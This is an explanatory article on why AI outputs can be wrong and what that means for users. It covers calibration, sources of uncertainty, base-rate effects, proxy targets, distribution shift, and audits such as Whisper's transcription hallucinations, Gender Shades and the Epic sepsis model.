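# Why AI Outputs Can Be Wrong, and What Users Need to Know About It

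## What does it mean for an AI output to be uncertain?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems turn an input into an output that people then act on, such as a label on a medical scan, a transcript of a conversation or a chatbot's answer to a question. Most current systems use machine learning, in which developers fit a mathematical model to a large collection of examples instead of writing out the rules of a task, and then apply the model to new cases. On many tasks these systems do as well as people or better, on average. They also make mistakes. A mistaken output usually looks no different from a correct one, and the person who receives it doesn't have the correct answer to compare it with.

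Researchers use the word "uncertainty" for several things that are easy to confuse. A person can be unsure whether an answer is right. A system can give its own answer a low score. The subject of the answer, such as tomorrow's weather, can itself be unsettled. Any one of these can occur without the others.

### The user's doubt

Zhang and Hußmann (2021), in *How to Manage Output Uncertainty*, use "output uncertainty" to mean the user's uncertainty about whether a particular AI output is correct. A system's average accuracy does not settle that question. A clinic may know that a test is right for 95 patients in 100, but as Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) point out in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a patient wants to know how reliable the result is in her own case.

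Zhang and Hußmann build their argument on two examples. The first is a car's brakes, which are a black box to the average driver. Drivers don't worry that they can't explain how the brakes work, because the car slows down when they press the pedal and not otherwise. The second is a program that sorts email by a short list of visible rules about sender, keywords and time. The user can read the rules and work out why each message landed where it did. But the rules only roughly capture how the user would have sorted the messages, so some will probably end up in the wrong folder, and the user can't know which ones without checking them by hand.

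A system is opaque if a person cannot see or understand how it reached its output. So an opaque system need not cause doubt, and a transparent one can still cause plenty. Zhang and Hußmann conclude that opacity contributes to the user's problem but is not the root of it. The brake example supports a slightly narrower claim. Opacity is acceptable in brakes because they almost never fail, but it is a much bigger problem for the user where errors are common.

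Output uncertainty is different from unpredictability. The email sorter applies the same rules to every message, so its behavior is predictable, but the user still has doubts about individual messages. Similarly, someone hoping to roll a six knows that the chance is one in six but doesn't know how the next throw will land.

Model confidence is the system's own estimate, as a number or in words, of how likely its output is to be correct. An output can be wrong even when confidence is high, or right when it is low. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two photographs that an image classifier mislabeled, one as "typewriter keyboard" with 83% confidence and the other as "stone wall" with 88%. Uncertainty can also increase without any change inside the system. *Expose Uncertainty, Instill Distrust, Avoid Explanations* (2021), a proposal for ethical guidelines, gives the example of programs that predict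 stock prices, whose real uncertainty rose when the COVID-19 pandemic began. A program's confidence scores may not reflect such a change.

Trust is a broader attitude toward a system than uncertainty about one of its outputs, and people's intuitions about trusting each other influence it. A physician can trust a diagnostic tool in general but doubt its result for a particular patient. Zhang and Hußmann treat output uncertainty as one of several influences on trust, and prefer to work with it because it is the simpler concept.

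### Wrong from a human perspective

A well-built AI system can work as designed and still produce a wrong output. Knowing roughly how two common kinds of system produce outputs helps explain how this happens.

A classifier sorts inputs into categories. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a program that reads handwritten zip codes. For each image of a digit, the program computes ten scores, one for each digit from 0 to 9, which add up to one. Each score is an estimate of *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of label *y* given input *x*, and the program returns the digit with the highest score. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the mismatch between its predictions and the known answers.

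Chatbots use language models, which developers typically first train to predict each word in a huge body of writing from the words before it. (The units are actually "tokens," which are words or pieces of words.) To produce an answer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, a sampling procedure picks one of the likely ones, and the process repeats with the new word added to the text. A second stage of training refines the model, often to reduce false statements, but the model still produces answers this way.

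Neither procedure by itself checks the output against the world. Developers can add such checks, for instance by letting a model search the web, but the core of the system still returns what is probable given its training. *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* (2024) states that developers train these models to reproduce tokens rather than to produce objective truth, and that nothing guarantees the answers are correct.

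*The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) describes a language model that was given a question about a surgeon. The question stated that the surgeon was the boy's father, had him say that he could not operate on his own son, and then asked who the surgeon was to the boy. The model answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. That is the correct answer to an old riddle, common on the web, that relies on listeners assuming surgeons are men. "Mother" was therefore a highly probable reply to anything resembling the riddle, even a version stating that the surgeon is the father. The paper describes such errors as nonsensical from a human perspective but predictable from the way the system works.

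An output is wrong from a human perspective, then, when it fails the person who needs it, whether or not it meets the criterion that the developers trained the system to meet. The surgeon answer fails in the plainest way, because it is false. Other outputs fail differently:

- An output can be unsupported. If a summary of a medical report adds a detail that the report does not contain, the detail might happen to be true, but the summary is still a bad summary.
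- It can answer a question the user did not mean to ask. Prabhudesai, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Understanding and Identifying Uncertainty in AI-Generated Responses*, imagine someone asking for the travel time from New York to London by train. The person might mean London, Ontario, or might have typed "train" instead of "plane." In the same way, a correct figure for a car's cargo space is no use to a buyer who wanted the figure with the rear seats down.
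- It can be unfit for the purpose. Stadelmann and colleagues give a hypothetical military case in which a system flags a site because it matches patterns of hostile activity from earlier conflicts. The match is real, but since the developers collected their data, the same pattern has come to indicate civilian logistics. The output is technically right, and acting on it could be a disaster.

Users who check an output by looking up its facts would catch the surgeon error but miss a correct cargo figure given for the wrong seat position.

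### Calibration, and where the uncertainty comes from

When an AI system reports its confidence as a number, calibration is how closely that number matches how often the system is right. A calibrated system's answers at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Rudner and Toner give the example of a classifier that examines retinal scans. If the classifier is well calibrated and gives each of ten scans an 80% probability of disease, about eight of the ten retinas are diseased. If only five are, the classifier is overconfident.

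Calibrated numbers are useful because a doctor would probably treat a patient with a 0.1% chance of disease differently from one with a 30% chance, although a simple yes-or-no classifier would label both healthy. But calibration describes groups of cases, so even with perfect calibration, the doctor looking at the ten scans does not know which two are healthy. The output is still uncertain, but as with the die, the size of the uncertainty is known. A program that gave every patient the clinic's average rate of disease would also be perfectly calibrated for that clinic, but it would not help the doctor tell which patients are more likely to be ill.

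Users cannot assume that a score is calibrated just because it looks like a probability. Rudner and Toner note that developers usually train classifiers to produce correct labels, not accurate probabilities, so there is no particular reason to believe that an output scored 99.9% is more likely to be correct than one scored 95%.

Calibration does not guarantee truthful text either. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves that a language model that meets a certain calibration condition after its first stage of training must state some falsehoods. The proof concerns arbitrary facts, whose truth nobody could work out from the training data, and holds even if that data contains no errors.

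Researchers commonly divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the world that more training data of the same kind would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more or better data could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with two examples. Nobody can predict a coin toss with better than even odds. Someone who knows no Swahili also has even odds of guessing whether "kichwa" means "head" or "tail", but a dictionary would resolve the uncertainty.

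The same contrast appears when people ask a chatbot questions. Prabhudesai and colleagues consider a drive across Manhattan, which might take anywhere from 20 to 45 minutes depending on traffic. The uncertainty is aleatoric, so the right answer is a range. A question about a 2024 car has a definite answer, but a model whose training data end in 2023 lacks the information to give it, so the uncertainty is epistemic. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) also classes the uncertainty from ambiguous phrases and from questions with several equally good answers as aleatoric. Its example of epistemic uncertainty is a model trained mainly on English and then applied to a language with little available text. Suitable examples in the user's prompt can also reduce epistemic uncertainty without new training, according to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation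 Models* (2026), a survey of the field.

A single percentage doesn't show whether uncertainty comes from chance or from missing information. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain may have excellent data about changeable weather, or almost no data. Waiting for more information makes sense in the second case but achieves little in the first. This distinction is a useful starting point, although *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls it "too crude" for language models.

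### How the five causes fit together

Five features of current AI systems feed output uncertainty, and they are not five versions of the same thing.

The statistical method produces errors because the most probable answer, given the training examples, is sometimes wrong for the case at hand. Unrepresentative data produce errors when the user's case differs from those examples. A hallucination is an error in which a generative model (one that produces text, images or sound) makes a plausible statement that is false or unsupported by its sources. Nondeterminism means that the same input can lead to different outputs on different runs. This is not an error in itself, since two differently worded answers can both be right, and a system that always gives the same output can repeat the same mistake. Opacity does not necessarily create errors, but it hides them, because a user who cannot follow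 how a system reached its output cannot see where it went wrong. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that every system based on neural networks, the type of model behind most current AI, is opaque in practice and in principle.

Distinguishing an output's stability from its correctness prevents some bad inferences. For instance, getting the same answer twice shows that the output is stable, but the answer could still be wrong.

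In real cases, the causes tend to occur together. OpenAI's Whisper system turns recorded speech into text. In April and May 2023, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through it for their paper *Careless Whisper* (2024). The recordings came from interviews with people who have aphasia (a language disorder caused by brain injury, often a stroke) and with a control group without it. In one recording, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter." The April transcript added instructions to combine softened butter in a large mixing bowl, and the May transcript added instructions to dip two or three sticks in egg wash.

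The extra sentences are hallucinations. They are fluent and plausible but absent from the audio. Similar text often follows talk of bread and butter, which fits the researchers' suspicion that Whisper's reliance on language modeling causes the hallucinations. The two versions differ even though the researchers left the system's randomness setting at zero, which should have made the transcripts nearly repeatable.

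The role of the training data is less clear. Hallucinations appeared in 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, note that speech datasets under-represent people with aphasia. In transcripts from October 2023, they found word error rates 6 to 10 percentage points higher for these speakers in all six commercial services they tested, including Whisper. This is consistent with a gap in the training data, but neither study shows that such a gap caused the invented sentences. Koenecke and colleagues did find that longer silences went along with more hallucinations, and that stretches without speech made up 41% of the recording time for speakers with aphasia and 15% for the control group.

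OpenAI has since improved the system. In December 2023, the researchers retested the 187 recordings that had produced hallucinations, and only 12 still did. But *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which a later version, Whisper large-v3, still wrote text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech.

The invented words are a problem for readers because they look just like the words that came from the recording. Koenecke and colleagues found the hallucinations by transcribing each recording twice and checking any passages that differed against human transcripts. They point out that this method misses any invention that came out the same both times. Someone with a single transcript and no recording cannot make even that comparison.

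## Why can a statistical method be wrong about the case at hand?

Whisper failed at its task when it invented sentences, but statistical models make errors even when they work as intended. Even the best possible model, fitted to plenty of accurate, up-to-date data, will be wrong about some people, because its predictions are based on what happened in similar past cases, and similar cases do not all turn out alike.

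### Identical inputs, different outcomes

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will return within a month of discharge, based on their age, diagnosis and length of stay. Among past patients, 1,000 had the same values for all three, and 300 of them came back. Nothing in the input distinguishes those 300 from the other 700, so the model has to make the same prediction for all of them. Predicting "will not return" produces the fewest errors, but it is wrong for 300 people.

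The lowest error rate that any classifier could reach on a given problem is the Bayes error. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, give a formula for problems with two possible outcomes. Write *η*(*x*) for the true probability that a case with input *x* turns out positive, which here means that the patient returns. The best possible classifier always picks the likelier outcome, so its chance of being wrong is the probability of the less likely one. The Bayes error is the average of that chance over all cases:

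Bayes error = average of min{*η*(*x*), 1 − *η*(*x*)}

If half of the hospital's patients have a 10% chance of returning and half have a 40% chance, the Bayes error is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%. Even a model that had these probabilities exactly right would predict that nobody returns and would be wrong for one patient in four.

More patient records would not lower this figure, but more information about each patient might, as Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. For instance, if the hospital also recorded whether patients live alone, some patients who had looked identical might split into one group that often returns and another that rarely does. But a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data, so epistemic uncertainty often increases as aleatoric uncertainty falls.

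Developers rarely know the lowest error rate possible on their problem, called the Bayes error. In *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025) tested several ways of estimating it on simulated data, where they could calculate the true value. The most accurate method, which compares each case with its nearest neighbors, needed at least 1,000 examples of each class to narrow the estimate to a range of under five percentage points. It needed 2,500 when each case had just four features, and a medical record can have hundreds.

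Disagreement among people is an unreliable basis for estimating the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve. CIFAR-10 is a well-known collection of photographs shrunk to a tiny size. Researchers later had around 50 people label each of the 10,000 images reserved for testing classifiers. For the task of sorting animals from everything else, Ushio and colleagues show that the Bayes error estimated from these people's disagreements is higher than the 0.05% error rate of an existing classifier, so the estimate was almost certainly too high.

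Calibrated scores can mislead in the same way, because a model that gives every case the average rate is also calibrated. Ushio and colleagues describe two equally common classes that don't overlap, so a perfect classifier would make no errors. Such a model would score every case at 50%, and putting those scores into the formula would give a Bayes error of 50%. A score near 50% therefore doesn't prove that a case is inherently unpredictable.

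### Why most alarms can be false

A statistical method with a low overall error rate can still be very likely to be wrong about a particular output. For example, a program might screen 10,000 people for a disease that 1% of them have. It flags 90% of the people who are ill (its sensitivity) and correctly reports a negative result for 95% of the people who are healthy (its specificity).

- Of the 100 people who are ill, 90 get an alarm and 10 get a false all-clear.
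- Of the 9,900 people who are healthy, 9,405 get the all-clear and 495 get a false alarm.

That makes 585 alarms, of which 90 are right, or about 15%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

*P*(ill | alarm) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.154

Most of the alarms are false because so few people have the disease. The test wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 healthy people, or 495, and correctly flags 90% of the 100 ill people, or 90. An all-clear is very reliable, since only 10 of the 9,415 people who get one are ill.

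The test is right for 9,495 of the 10,000 people, so its maker could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 95%. But that number would badly mislead a person who has just had an alarm. Accuracy is also a poor way to choose between tests here, because a program that told everyone they were healthy would be 99% accurate.

How much to trust an alarm also depends on who takes the test. If doctors used it only on patients with symptoms, and 20% of those patients had the disease, 10,000 tests would produce 1,800 true alarms and 400 false ones, so 82% of the alarms would be right. (This assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which they may not.) A doctor who got used to the test in a specialist clinic would trust its alarms far too much in a screening program.

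### Choosing a threshold

Most classifiers compute a score and then compare it with a threshold. A threshold of 50%, which amounts to picking the more likely label, would be a poor choice for screening. The people with alarms have, on average, a 15% chance of being ill, so a program using that threshold would label most of them healthy.

Developers can lower the threshold to catch more ill people, but this also causes more false alarms. Raising it has the opposite effects. The table shows the same 10,000 people at three thresholds. The middle row shows the test described above. The other rows use made-up figures, with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 85% at the low threshold, and 60% and 99% at the high one.

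| Threshold | Ill people caught | Ill people missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 2 | 1,485 | 6% |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| High | 60 | 40 | 99 | 38% |

The high threshold produces the fewest errors, 139 compared with 1,487 at the low one, but it misses 40 people who are ill. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a case is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, the program does the least harm by raising an alarm whenever the probability of illness is above 1/(1 + *k*). For *k* = 19, the threshold is 5%. The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, and someone has to choose *k*, a judgment about people's welfare that can't be determined from the data alone. A patient who sees only the word "positive" doesn't know what that person chose. In this example, the word could mean a 6% or a 38%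 chance of illness.

### The reference class problem

Someone whose test raises an alarm belongs to the 10,000 people in the program, for whom the test is right 95% of the time, and also to the 585 people with alarms, for whom it is right 15% of the time. The smaller group is clearly the better guide because it is part of the larger one and also takes the test result into account. Many choices between groups are harder. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses a life insurer that wants to know the probability that a customer, Alice, will die in the next 12 months. The insurer could look at past customers of her age or those with her medical conditions. These groups overlap, but neither contains the other, and their death rates may differ.

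This is the reference class problem. A person belongs to many groups with different rates, and the data don't determine which rate applies to that person. The insurer can't solve this by using only past customers who were exactly like Alice, because there weren't any. Roth and Tolbert argue that machine learning also has this problem, since training a model amounts to finding suitable groups automatically.

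The choice can make a big difference in practice. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, reviews a 1995 study by Lemeshow and colleagues that compared two models for predicting death in intensive care, using data from 11,320 patients. The models were about equally well calibrated and about equally good at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones, and the average difference between their predictions was one percentage point. But the two predictions for an individual patient differed by 10 to 20 percentage points in 19.1% of cases and by more than 20 points in another 19.8%. One model used 12 risk factors and the other 13, with only three in common.

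Stern explains how this can happen with an example of six patients, three of whom will have some event, such as a heart attack. A risk model splits them into a high-risk group of three, two of whom have the event, and a low-risk group of three, one of whom does. There are nine ways to make such a split, and all nine are equally good by the usual measures. Yet every patient is "high risk" under some splits and "low risk" under others.

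Stern concludes that a person has no single true risk, only a risk relative to the factors someone chose to consider, and that doctors who use such estimates should know that valid methods can give very different results. The warning is sound, but the intensive care data don't show that the disagreement was impossible to reduce. Roth and Tolbert describe a method in which developers take all the patients to whom one model assigns a much higher risk than the other, and count how many died. The models' average predictions for this group are far apart, so at most one can match the actual death rate, and developers can use the result to correct the other. With enough data, two models that keep passing such tests can't disagree strongly about a large share of the population. But the method needs many patients, so it can't resolve a disagreement about Alice alone.

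*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) denies that this is a real problem, because different prediction methods are calibrated for different groups and people can pick one that is calibrated for the groups they care about. That is good advice for an insurer, which cares about its whole pool of customers, but Alice cares about one person and would still have to decide which of her groups matters. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) raises a similar problem with the claim that a risk score calibrated within each group, such as each racial group, means the same thing for everyone. The claim assumes without argument that those are the right groups for judging an individual.

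### Conformal prediction: a guarantee on average

A system can give a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and guarantee how often the set contains the right answer. Conformal prediction is a popular way to do this, and it works with any classifier that scores the possible labels. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) describes the procedure. Suppose a model sorts eye scans into three categories, and its developers want the set to contain the right category at least 80% of the time.

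1. The developers set aside some scans with known diagnoses that the model did not see in training. Real projects use far more, but nine are enough for an example.
2. For each scan, they compute how badly the model's output fits the correct diagnosis. A simple measure is one minus the probability that the model gave to that diagnosis. Say the nine results, in order, are 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.85.
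3. They choose a cutoff. With *n* scans and a permitted error rate of *α*, the cutoff is the result in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cutoff is the eighth result, 0.60.
4. For a new scan, the program computes the same measure for every possible label and keeps the labels that fall below the cutoff.

Suppose the model gives a new scan a 55% probability of diabetic retinopathy, a 42% probability of macular degeneration and a 3% probability of being healthy. The measures are 0.45, 0.58 and 0.97, so the program outputs the two diseases and leaves out "healthy." For a clearer scan, with probabilities of 94%, 4% and 2%, it outputs just one label, and this smaller set indicates less uncertainty.

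The guarantee follows from how the measures rank. If the new scan comes from the same source as the nine, the measure for its correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten are put in order. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the correct diagnosis is in the set. This holds even if the model's probabilities aren't calibrated or the model is bad, but a bad model's sets are usually too large to be of much use.

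The 80% is an average over all patients, and the rate can be much lower for some kinds of patient. In the screening program, giving every person the one-label set "healthy" would satisfy a 95% guarantee because the set would be right for 99% of people, even though it would be wrong for all 100 who are ill.

Developers can improve on this by running the procedure separately for each group they care about, such as each age group. Cresswell notes that the sets then tend to get larger, and that each group has fewer scans for setting its cutoff, which makes the real success rate more likely to fall short of the target. Developers also have to choose the groups in advance, which brings back the reference class problem. They can't run the procedure for a single patient, because there would be no past scans left to set the cutoff with. The guarantee also no longer holds if new patients differ systematically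 from the earlier ones, and Rudner and Toner warn that such differences are often impossible to detect.

### Predicting a stand-in

A conformal set or a calibrated probability applies only to the quantity that the developers trained the model to predict. When they can't easily measure what users want to know, they often train the model to predict a proxy, a related quantity that is easier to measure.

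Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied the effects of such a choice in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Health systems in the United States use a commercial algorithm to find patients for programs that give extra nursing and appointments to people with complex health needs. The algorithm uses a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs in the next. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for enrollment if their scores were above the 97th percentile. It asked primary care doctors to consider whether patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles would benefit. The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients with their later costs and health.

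The scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But the scores badly understated how sick Black patients were relative to White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Diagnoses are an imperfect measure of health because a person has to see a doctor to get one, but blood pressure readings and lab tests also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

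The cause was that Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to care documented in the wider literature, including transportation, work and child care, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. An algorithm that predicted costs correctly would therefore underestimate the needs of Black patients. A hospital that compared the scores with patients' later costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

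To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers simulated a program that replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the cutoff. The share of Black patients above the cutoff rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The switch made the model only somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, with the highest-risk group accounting for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%.

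The doctors who saw the scores corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. If the program had taken the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level, 26.9% would have been Black.

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At the same risk scores, Black patients in this national dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company then tried a target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. This was still a test result in 2019, when the researchers said they hoped to build such improvements into a future version. Obermeyer later said in Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are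 Biases Prevalent in Algorithms* that he and his colleagues had found similar results with other partners, in and outside health care.

Within days, on October 25, 2019, New York's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum developed the algorithm. Government Technology quotes their demand that the company show the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. The letter called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not," according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. Omar recounts in *Unabashed Bias* that the manufacturer defended the algorithm's accuracy for its original purpose and called on its hospital and health system customers to make sure that underserved patients received effective care. The claim about accuracy was fair, because the scores did predict cost. But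 hospitals were using them to decide who needed help, and a doctor looking at a patient's score had no way to see the difference between predicted cost and need.

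## What happens when the training data do not represent the user's case?

Even a model with the right target can go wrong if its developers trained it on cases that differ from the user's. When it has few or no relevant examples, its output depends on patterns from other cases, which may not hold for the user's. The hospital algorithm had a different problem, because it had plenty of data on the patients it scored but predicted cost, which was the wrong target.

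Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car that was trained in San Francisco, where snow is unlikely, and then has to drive through a Boston winter.

### Four gaps in the data

Some groups of people, such as speakers with aphasia, rarely appear in training data. Even a representative sample of 5,000 people includes only about 50 from a group that makes up 1% of the population, and with so few examples, the model's estimates for that group are rough. Training also tends to favor the majority, because most training procedures reduce the average error over all examples. A model will usually learn a pattern that improves results for nine tenths of cases even if it makes the results worse for the rest.

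A model can also be used in a place that differs from the one its data came from. For example, a model trained at one hospital may be used at another that has older patients, orders blood tests at different times or uses a different brand of scanner. If all the training images came from one scanner, the model may have learned quirks of that scanner along with signs of disease, and the training data would provide no way to tell the two apart.

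The world also changes after developers finish collecting data. A language model's training text ends at a date called the training cut-off. If a user asks a model without web access who leads a country, it may name the person who led it before the last election. That answer used to be right, and thousands of pages in the training data may support it. Other kinds of model can also become outdated. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical military system that recognizes enemy vehicles from images, partly by their camouflage. If the enemy later adopts a new camouflage pattern, the system's training data will contain no examples of it.

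Finally, some languages and cultures have produced little text for a model to learn from. Far more writing is available in English than in most of the world's languages. In a language with little text, a model has fewer examples of the grammar and of the facts that people mostly write about in that language, such as local laws or farming practices. It may fill the gaps by translating information from English-language sources into fluent sentences, so fluency is a poor sign of knowledge. Users who write in English can have the same problem. A tenant in Nairobi who asks in English how to get a deposit back might receive an answer that applies in London or New York.

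### How an average hides a weak group

Suppose that a model is right 95% of the time for nine tenths of its users and 70% of the time for the remaining tenth. Its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%

In 10,000 cases, the model makes 450 errors among the 9,000 people in the large group and 300 among the 1,000 in the small one. The small group has 10% of the users but 40% of the errors. Overall accuracy is 92.5%, only slightly below the large group's 95%, so users can't tell from the overall figure that the error rate is six times as high in the small group.

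Averages can also lead developers to pick the wrong model. If a second model were right for 94% of the large group and 78% of the small one, its overall accuracy would be 92.4%. A developer who compared only the averages would reject it, even though its accuracy is just one percentage point lower for the large group and eight points higher for the small one.

Testing each group separately would reveal the difference, but only if developers think to test the small group and include enough people from it. On a test with 50 of them, a model whose true accuracy is 70% could easily score from about 57% to 83%.

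### Errors in face analysis

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. The people in two existing collections of test photographs were mostly lighter-skinned (79.6% and 86.2%), so Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced collection, with photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden.

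Overall, the programs were right for 87.9% to 93.7% of the faces. The table shows how the error rates differed by group.

| Program | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

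Splitting the results by sex alone or by skin type alone would have hidden much of the problem. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned people, but nearly all of the people it misclassified in that group were women.

The programs misclassified 23.8% to 36.0% of the darker-skinned women in the South African parliament, which had consistent, high-quality portraits of both lighter-skinned and darker-skinned members. This suggests that the gap did not arise only because the European portraits tended to be better photographs than the African ones. The study could not show directly that the training data were at fault, because none of the companies said what data it had used. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the cause may be face shapes or ways of presenting gender that are associated with skin color and were less common in the training data, rather than skin color itself.

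Those error rates are now out of date. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports that all three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. By August 2018, their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for the same group, compared with overall rates of 8.66% and 6.60%. This suggests that the gap was fixable and that being named in public pushed companies to fix it. However, the retest used the same collection of politicians, so it is weaker evidence of how the new versions handled other faces.

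More recently, a similar gap appeared in software that British police use to search photographs of people they have arrested. The software compares a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, with a database and returns the closest matches. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test with pictures of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images, balanced by sex and ethnicity. When the volunteer was in the database and the software had no minimum score for a match, the top result was correct in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that, at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of such searches.

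But police often search for someone who is not in the database, in which case every match is false. With the minimum score at 0.8, these searches produced a false match for 0.04% of White volunteers, 4.0% of Asian volunteers and 5.5% of Black volunteers. The 5.5% average is misleading, because the rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. Raising the minimum to 0.9 eliminated the false matches, but the software then found only 87% of the Black volunteers who were in the database, compared with 91% of the White and 98% of the Asian ones.

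The people at risk from a false match are those in the database who resemble the person in the picture. The laboratory measured the software's errors but did not examine its training data, so the test does not show what caused the errors.

### A sepsis model in different hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company based the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

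In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the Epic sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. They measured how well its scores separated patients with and without sepsis using the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The Epic model got 0.63. With alerts set to go off at a score of 6, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. Only about 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

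Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, and different patients don't fully explain the drop. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but the two sides defined sepsis differently. Epic relied on billing codes, which the researcher considers imprecise. The model also used antibiotics as an input, and doctors often order those because they already suspect an infection.

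There is better evidence that the Epic sepsis model's performance depends on the hospital. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

When the COVID-19 pandemic began, the patients changed at every hospital at once. Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the number of daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, or about 2.2 times as many alerts per patient. Some of the extra alerts may have been right, since hospitals had canceled planned surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. The study didn't measure how many were false. Nurses at Michigan found the number of alerts unmanageable, and the hospital paused the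 alerts.

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can fine-tune, which means training it further on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. The new version outperformed the original at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84. Its accuracy did not differ much by age, sex, race or ethnicity, apart from differences that followed how common sepsis was in each group.

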